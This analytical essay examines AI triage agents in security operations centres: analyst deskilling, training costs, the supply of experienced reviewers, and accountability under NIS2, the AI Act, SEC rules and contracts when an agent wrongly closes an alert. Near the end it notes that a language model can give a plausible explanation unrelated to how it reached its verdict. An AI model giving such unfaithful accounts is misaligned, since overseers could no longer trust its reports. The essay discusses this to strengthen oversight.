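Nobody has yet measured the skills of SOC analysts before and after an agent took over their routine cases. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspected growths on the screen, but whose doctors still performed some procedures without it.

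The researchers compared those unaided procedures in the three months before and after the software arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The experts' detection rate fell by a fifth in only three months, and the software may not be the only cause. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The number of colonoscopies also nearly doubled in the second period, which could have made the doctors more hurried. Even with the software's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than before they started using it, which suggests that something else had changed too.

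The comparison with triage is loose because these doctors lost some of a skill they already had, whereas a new analyst may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, reports a randomised trial that is closer to the new analyst's situation. The researchers asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks using a software library none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant, and afterwards everyone took a quiz without one.

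In one study, programmers who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, which is worrying because analysts increasingly have to check an agent's work. The assistant saved about two minutes, which could be due to chance. The programmers without it ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. Junior analysts learn in a similar way when they search the wrong log before finding the right one.

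How people used the assistant seems to have affected their quiz scores. Those who handed it the work scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it for explanations or questioned its code scored 65% or more. The participants chose their own approach, though, so the higher scorers may have been keener to learn. The trial also covered only one short session, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show how a year of working with a triage agent would affect analysts, who would have time to fill gaps in their knowledge.

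### Where AI speeds up learning

Cisco, however, cites an experiment by Lira and colleagues in which people who practised writing with AI put in less effort but did better in later tests without it. The findings may differ because a good AI draft gives learners an example to study, whereas they can move on from a finished program without reading it.

A triage agent's report could serve as an example for new analysts if it shows each query and result. They could then follow a competent investigation many times a day, more often than most senior analysts have time to demonstrate one. They will learn more if they first write down their own verdict and the searches they would run, and then compare these with the agent's.

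Some SOCs already use language models for teaching. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues about an assistant that trains new analysts from the company's own documents, especially in its Indian office, where turnover is high. The assistant writes training material by topic and skill level, and analysts earn badges by passing its tests. It generates new questions, so analysts can't memorise old ones. "Onboarding is now much faster," the chief said, but gave no figures for how long it took before or how well the trainees later performed.

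A security engineer in the same study described a searchable assistant that answers juniors' questions about the SOC's many systems, leaving seniors more time for important work. But a senior who answers a question also learns what the junior doesn't understand. A SOC could keep some of that benefit by having a senior read the questions juniors ask the assistant each week.

The interviewees raised a problem that applies to both assistants. Some thought only experts can reliably spot a language model's errors, while others considered the tools most helpful to juniors. A newcomer who asks why a server sends data abroad at night may not recognise an invented answer. Links to the underlying documents would let her check it, provided someone has kept the documents up to date.

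### What it costs to replace the practice

Cisco recommends that juniors spend set periods doing basic tasks by hand, and compares this to airline pilots rehearsing engine failures in simulators. Suppose the example SOC has four trainees, and each works without AI for half a day a week on alerts drawn at random from the whole queue. At ten minutes per alert, each trainee handles 24 alerts, and the four spend 16 hours in total. The agent saves analysts about 250 hours by sparing them 1,500 alerts, so this practice takes up around 6% of the time saved. The SOC can also count these alerts towards its blind review if an experienced analyst checks the verdicts.

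On these shifts, trainees would learn what normal activity looks like but almost nothing about attacks. With 20 attack alerts in a queue of 10,000, each trainee would see one about every five months.

New analysts can practise on replayed cases when the routine ones are gone. A SOC that has tested its agent on old alerts already has a set of cases with known answers, restored logs and harmless lookalikes. If each new case takes three hours to prepare, adding 40 would take three working weeks. A trainee who spent 20 minutes on each would finish them in about 13 hours. Unlike in the live queue, trainees find out at once when they have dismissed an attack. However, they pass answers on to one another, and those used to exercises full of attacks may escalate too much when they return to real alerts. The SOC should therefore keep adding new cases and use far more harmless ones than attacks.

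A rotation through detection engineering gives a trainee another way to learn the same logs. She writes or retunes a rule, runs it on past data, and sees which ordinary activity triggers it. The rotation may also improve her job prospects, if the mix in D3 Security's postings is typical. But the engineers whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed described rule writing as slow work that requires careful adjustment, and a faulty rule could flood the queue or miss an attack, so an experienced engineer has to review the trainee's rules. Shoard warns in Cybersecurity Dive that staff who use AI to write such queries may fail to develop investigative skills, so the trainee should write the first version herself.

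Apprenticeships cost more because they provide a job as well as practice. Cisco describes one, run by the University of the District of Columbia with Accenture and two other organisations, that pays apprentices for 12 months, with 15 weeks of technical training followed by nine months on Accenture's teams. Cisco offers it as an illustration and gives no results. Besides paying wages, the employer has to find supervisors, and if each apprentice needs four hours of a senior analyst's time a week, two apprentices take up a fifth of that analyst's working week. The employer may then lose its apprentices to a competitor that trained nobody, so there is good reason to share the cost among several employers or with a university.

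A SOC can't tell whether its analysts are learning unless it tests them without AI. The fall in detection rate at the Polish centres was visible only because doctors there still did some procedures unaided. A SOC that routes everything through its agent has no such comparison. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, a team of eight analysts would need to judge roughly 290 attack cases in each round of testing, or about 37 each. With an equal number of harmless cases and five minutes per case, the test would take each analyst about six hours, which is manageable twice a year. A shorter test can't measure a change in the team, but it can still show that an individual doesn't know how to search a particular log.

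### When a hiring cut reaches the reviewers

A SOC that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately, while the shortage of experienced reviewers appears years later. A larger organisation than the example SOC shows the delay more clearly. Suppose it has 12 analysts experienced enough to review an agent's work, and one in six leaves each year. It hires four juniors a year. They need three years to become reviewers, and half leave before then. Two people therefore qualify each year, exactly replacing the two who leave:

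reviewers next year = reviewers now × 5/6 + juniors hired three years earlier × 1/2

The organisation then cuts its intake from four to one. The table shows what happens if it never reverses the cut and if it goes back to hiring four in year 4.

| Years after the cut | Reviewers, cut continues | Reviewers, hiring resumes in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
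| 5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9.3 |

The cut appears harmless for more than two years because the juniors hired earlier keep qualifying. If the organisation needs nine reviewers, it runs short in year 5. It has already resumed hiring by then, but the new juniors don't qualify until year 7, and it has fewer than nine reviewers until year 9. If a manager waits for a shortage before acting, the shortage will therefore last several years.

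The result depends heavily on how many juniors stay. If three-quarters became reviewers instead of half, the organisation could cut its intake by a third, from four a year to fewer than three, and still produce as many reviewers. Automation might improve retention by removing tasks that few people find meaningful, such as copying addresses between browser tabs. Crowley found that meaningful work does most to keep SOC staff. Good agents may also reduce the number of reviewers needed. But managers may be slow to notice if people are leaving. In Crowley's survey, 59% of security leaders thought management paid close attention to SOC hiring and retention, compared with 32% of practitioners.

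An organisation can also hire reviewers from other companies, but not every employer can do this at once, and the new reviewers still have to learn what is normal in their new workplace. James Lyne, chief executive of the SANS Institute, warns in Intelligent CISO that even a false signal that AI will replace junior staff could leave the industry short of senior staff if it discourages people from learning the basics.

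If training takes three years, a cut in junior hiring in 2025 would not begin to reduce the supply of reviewers until 2028. In this example, hiring three-quarters fewer juniors would leave the organisation one or two people short that year. If a third of senior roles do stay empty for more than a year by then, as Gartner forecasts, the main cause will probably be rising demand or employers having hired too few juniors before triage agents arrived.

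## Who answers for an attack the agent dismissed

When a junior analyst wrongly closes an alert, the ticket shows who made the decision, but if an agent closes it, the ticket may name nobody or someone who never saw the alert. A hypothetical example makes it easier to see who could have prevented such a mistake.

A Portuguese food wholesaler pays a security service to watch its systems. The service licenses a triage agent from a software vendor and lets it close the alerts it judges harmless. At 02:14 on a Tuesday, an alert fires because an employee's account has signed in from Singapore forty minutes after signing in from Lisbon. The agent finds that the address belongs to a hotel's VPN. It searches the mail log for a new forwarding rule, finds none, and closes the alert at 02:16.

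The sign-in came from a thief, who did create a forwarding rule. The agent missed the rule because the wholesaler had moved to a new mail system three weeks earlier, and the new log uses a different name for the field the agent searches. Nine days after the sign-in, ransomware locks the wholesaler's ordering and warehouse systems. Investigators trace the intrusion to the closed alert, and the wholesaler asks the service who decided it was harmless. The ticket carries the name of the analyst on shift because the software fills it in automatically.

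### What each of them controlled

| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst on shift | The alerts that the agent escalated to her | Nothing about this alert, unless she searched the closed ones |
| SOC manager at the service | Which alerts the agent may close, and when to test it | That nobody had tested the agent since the mail system changed |
| The security service | Staffing, the choice of agent, and how news of a customer's changes reaches the SOC | How often the agent dismisses planted attacks |
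| The wholesaler's security chief | The choice of service and the terms of the contract | That the service's monthly reports gave closing times but no miss rate |
| The software vendor | The agent's design and default settings | That the agent treats an empty search as reassuring |

The analyst had almost no chance of catching the mistake. If the agent closes 9,500 alerts a week, as in the example SOC, it closes about 450 during an eight-hour shift. Rechecking them all at ten minutes each would take her 75 hours.

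The SOC manager had a much better chance of catching the problem, because a change to a log source calls for a new test of the agent. If the renamed field made the agent dismiss four out of five attacks of this kind, and the manager had planted five of them, the chance that the agent escalated all five would have been 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. A random weekly sample of 300 closures would have had only a 3% chance of including this alert.

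The manager didn't know about the new mail system because the service's account manager hadn't passed on an email about it from the wholesaler's IT department. The service is responsible for that failure, since it had no procedure for running a test when a customer reported a change.

The security chief could have asked for a miss rate before signing. He may have felt he had little choice about using the agent, since practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that competitive pressure leaves few alternatives to adopting language models. The vendor could not have known that one customer had renamed a field, but it could have designed the agent to distinguish a search that finds no records from a search for a field the log doesn't have.

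The service's management bears most of the responsibility because it had the authority and the means to test the agent. The security chief and the vendor share the rest.

The service can say in partial defence that, before it had an agent, its analysts might never have opened this alert, so the wholesaler may be no worse off. But an investigator or a later shift can see that an alert is unopened and still pick it up, whereas the agent had attached a reason for ignoring this one.

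### The moral crumple zone

If the service blames the analyst whose name is on the ticket, she becomes what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system she had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

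One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because the reading they relied on suggested there was too much water. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored a recurring filter problem and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

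The analyst in the invented example had no sign that anything was wrong, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island at least had alarms in front of them. Responsibility is less clear-cut when an analyst has a case open and clicks Elastic's one-click button to agree with its agent, which assigns the case to her. She has made a decision, but how far she should answer for it depends on how many cases her manager expected her to approve that day.

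The idea can also excuse too much. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. US accident investigators later found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The driver and the company can both be at fault. Similarly, an analyst deserves blame if she approved the verdict without looking at the evidence, when it was on her screen and she had enough time to read it.

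### What European law requires of management

European law puts the main duty on a company's top managers. The European Union (2022) adopted the NIS2 directive to raise cybersecurity standards in sectors such as energy, health and food, and member states apply it through national law. The directive covers managed security providers and many of their customers, so both the service and a sufficiently large wholesaler would have their own duties.

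Article 20 requires management bodies to approve their organisation's security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and attend training. Member states must ensure that managers can be held liable if the organisation breaks Article 21, which requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures. A missed alert or a successful attack does not by itself mean that the organisation has broken Article 21. The wholesaler's board would have to show that its arrangements were reasonable given the risk, the cost and the state of the art.

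Among its minimum measures, Article 21 requires organisations to have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work, and to consider the weaknesses and security practices of each direct supplier. These two requirements matter especially for a triage agent. The directive doesn't mention agents or miss rates, but a board that could show the results of planted tests would be in a much stronger position than one that had approved the agent because it cut alerts by 99%.

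The Commission has proposed amending NIS2 through a broader law, the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the proposal still had to go through the legislative process in July 2026, and disagreement about its content had delayed a vote.

### When a company is "aware"

NIS2 also sets reporting deadlines for significant incidents, which include those capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage. An organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. The deadlines in the invented case depend on when the wholesaler became aware:

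| Possible start of awareness | Early warning due | Notification due |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:16, when the agent closed the alert | Wednesday 02:16 | Friday 02:16 |
| Thursday 05:40, nine days later, when an analyst at the service saw the ransomware | Friday 05:40 | Sunday 05:40 |
| Thursday 07:30, when the service telephoned the wholesaler | Friday 07:30 | Sunday 07:30 |

If the agent's reading of the alert counted, the wholesaler would have missed both deadlines six days before anyone noticed the attack. That interpretation seems unlikely, because the agent had some of the evidence but concluded that nothing was wrong, so no person or program had recognised an incident.

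The case would be harder if the agent had judged the sign-in malicious at 02:16 but nobody had read its report until 08:00. The company chose the agent to make this judgment, so a regulator could reasonably count from 02:16. The company could reply that it needed a person to confirm the verdict because agents raise false alarms.

NIS2's reporting article does not define "aware" or mention incidents that only software has recognised. Guidance on the EU's data protection law treats an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened, and expects it to investigate suspicions promptly. That standard would probably protect a company that checked the agent's verdict within an hour or two, but it leaves open whether a company counts as reasonably certain when only its agent has concluded that a breach happened.

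A cautious company can count its 24-hour reporting deadline from the moment the agent classifies activity as malicious. Reporting early carries little legal risk, because under NIS2 notifying does not itself increase an organisation's liability. The hired service should also have a deadline for telling its customer, or the customer may lose part of its 24 hours before it hears of the attack.

### Whether the AI Act requires human oversight

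Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Most triage agents are probably outside the Act's high-risk class, so the article wouldn't apply to them.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The Commission's draft guidelines do the same, distinguishing a "safety component" from a "cybersecurity component", according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

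A triage agent could arguably still count as a safety component under the Act. The definition has always included a component whose failure endangers health and safety, and an agent that dismissed an attack on a hospital could well endanger patients. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate law from the proposal to amend NIS2, kept that part of the definition when it clarified the rest. Recital 55 makes this reading hard to defend, but a recital only helps to interpret the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding either, and they leave the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

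The word "solely" could also cause trouble when an agent has more than one purpose. A power company's agent might read security alerts and also look for anomalies in the grid to support decisions about shutdowns. The European Commission's online guidance lists those two uses as separate examples.

Different rules apply to AI built into regulated products. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines name cybersecurity systems as potentially within the scope of these rules. A false negative that endangers people can be enough to make such a system a safety component, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). This might affect intrusion detection inside a medical device but should not affect an agent that reads a wholesaler's sign-in alerts.

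Software that grades the analysts may be more likely to count as high-risk than the agent that replaces them. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, says the guidelines confirm that high-risk systems include those that assign tasks to workers or monitor their performance. A tool that scores each analyst's tickets could qualify, especially if managers use the scores to decide on promotions. Human involvement alone would not exempt the tool.

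None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Any organisation that uses a triage agent must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

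### American disclosure rules and the SolarWinds case

If the wholesaler were listed in the United States, its disclosure deadline would depend on a human decision. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The four days would not start when an agent wrongly dismissed an attack, but a company that left a verdict of malicious activity unread for a week might have to defend the delay.

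The SEC has also tried to hold a security chief personally responsible. In October 2023 it sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, after hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' networks. The SEC accused both of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 on terms that prevent it from suing again over the same claims.

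The case was mainly about what SolarWinds had told the public, but one of the dismissed claims concerned something that closely resembles a triage failure. SolarWinds staff had rated the severity of two earlier incidents too low, so the reports never reached senior executives. The judge found that two such errors were not enough to show that the company's system for escalating incidents was deficient.

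That reasoning would help a company whose agent made one mistake. It would help less if the agent had repeated the mistake on every alert that depended on the renamed field, because that looks more like a defect in the system. The end of the case also doesn't protect a security chief who tells investors that people review every alert when in fact an agent closes most of them.

### What contracts promise

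In the invented case, the service had promised to review every alert within 15 minutes, and the agent closed this one in two. The service can claim it kept its promise, while the wholesaler can say it expected a person to review the alert. The contract was written before the service bought the agent, and nobody had updated the wording.

Vendors promise little about detection in their published terms. CrowdStrike states in its standard terms that it does not guarantee to find every threat, and it limits its liability to roughly the fees the customer has paid. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and CrowdStrike has sold a managed service with a warranty of up to $1 million towards the cost of a breach. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, business customers are responsible for judging whether a model's output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it.

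Each of these exclusions is reasonable by itself, since no supplier can promise to catch every attack. But together they can leave only the customer responsible for checking. The model's developer leaves the checking to the vendor, the vendor to the service, and the service to a wholesaler that may not be able to see the agent's searches.

ADVANT Nctm reports that, under the draft AI Act guidelines, a general clause excluding high-risk uses is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the provider's marketing promotes those uses. This principle covers how regulators classify a system, not who pays for a missed attack, but buyers can make the same comparison between a vendor's sales material and its terms. If a vendor advertises fully automatic triage but its terms require human review, someone other than the vendor has to pay for the reviewers.

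The wholesaler could have asked for several things that cost the service little:

- a statement of which alerts an agent may close without a person reading them
- a copy of the agent's record for each closure, in a form that the wholesaler can search
- permission to plant its own attacks without warning the service
- the right to have a person take over any class of alerts, at a price set in advance

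### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports clear responsibility but offers little help with alerts an agent has closed. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to make people meaningfully accountable and to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval. Such checkpoints suit actions like suspending an account, but they are impractical for an agent that closes 9,500 alerts a week.

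The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI, and one of its three areas is the use of AI for defence. Under the framework, organisations should establish, communicate and enforce roles, responsibilities and authorities. A SOC can use the framework as a checklist to decide who does what, but it doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate.

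At a Gartner conference that Cybersecurity Dive covered, one security director said businesses should "make sure all the actions are validated", which is more than is practical. Gartner's Dennis Xu doubted that employees could keep up with how fast companies are building agents, and proposed using other agents to monitor them. A SOC can reconcile these positions by recording every decision and having people check the ones its tests and risk rules select.

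### A record that shows who decided

A useful record lets an investigator reconstruct the decision without asking the agent to explain itself afterwards. For the Singapore sign-in, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | The alert, and a lookup that matched the address to a hotel VPN |
| Searches run | Mail log, previous 24 hours, forwarding rules: no records; the requested field does not exist in this log |
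| Checks left out | The device and browser normally used; other activity on the account |
| Model and instructions | Exact version of each, and the date when that combination last passed a test |
| Verdict | Harmless, high confidence, closed automatically at 02:16 |
| Reviewer | None |
| Time spent | Agent 11 seconds, people 0 |
| Permission to close | SOC manager, for all Impossible Travel alerts, four months earlier |

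The last field contains the answer to the wholesaler's question. The SOC manager decided that the agent could close alerts of this kind, but nobody decided that this sign-in was harmless. The entry for searches shows why the verdict was wrong, and the test date shows that nobody had checked the agent since the mail system changed.

The software should enter a reviewer's name only if that person opened the alert. It should also record how long she had it open and whether she saw the agent's verdict first. A manager could misuse these times to push analysts to work faster, so the SOC should use them to evaluate the review process rather than to rank individuals. If most approvals take four seconds, for example, the manager has probably assigned too many alerts.

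The record should also include the agent's written explanation, but this can't replace the list of searches, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its verdict. The software should save the queries and results as they happen, somewhere the agent cannot edit them. At 50 kilobytes per closure, a year of records for 9,500 closures a week would take up only about 25 gigabytes, although the underlying logs would need far more.

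### What a named owner needs

A record can show that nobody was watching the agent, but a SOC still has to assign someone to watch it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides responsibility for risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It concerns companies that develop AI models, so it doesn't bind a SOC, but the division works well for a triage agent. The board oversees the arrangement, one named person owns the risk, engineers monitor the agent, and someone outside the SOC checks that the tests are run honestly. A small SOC can combine some of these roles, but the risk owner should not be the only person checking their own work.

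The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This rule probably won't apply to most triage agents, but a SOC can adopt it voluntarily.

**Authority** means that the owner can immediately stop the agent from closing a class of alerts, without asking the person whose budget depends on the savings. She also needs a deputy with the same power at night and at weekends. In the invented case, the SOC manager could have stopped the agent, but each week it kept running improved the closing times in his monthly report. He would have needed his superiors' permission to let those figures get worse.

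The staffing plan has to include **time** for the owner's work. A manager who adds the role to a full-time job without removing other work has not really assigned it. If the owner spends one eight-hour day a week reading test results, reviewing changes to logs and models, and examining misses, that takes about 3% of the 250 analyst hours the agent saves each week in the example SOC. Planting attacks and reading samples take additional staff time.

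**Competence** means the owner has investigated alerts by hand and can tell from a list of the agent's queries what it failed to check. She also has to hear about changes that affect the agent. The wholesaler's email about its new mail system should have gone directly to her, and the agent should have lost permission to close the affected alerts until it passed a new test.

An organisation that names an owner but gives her none of these things has only chosen in advance whom to blame. She should be able to refuse the role on those terms in writing and copy in the managers who approved the agent.
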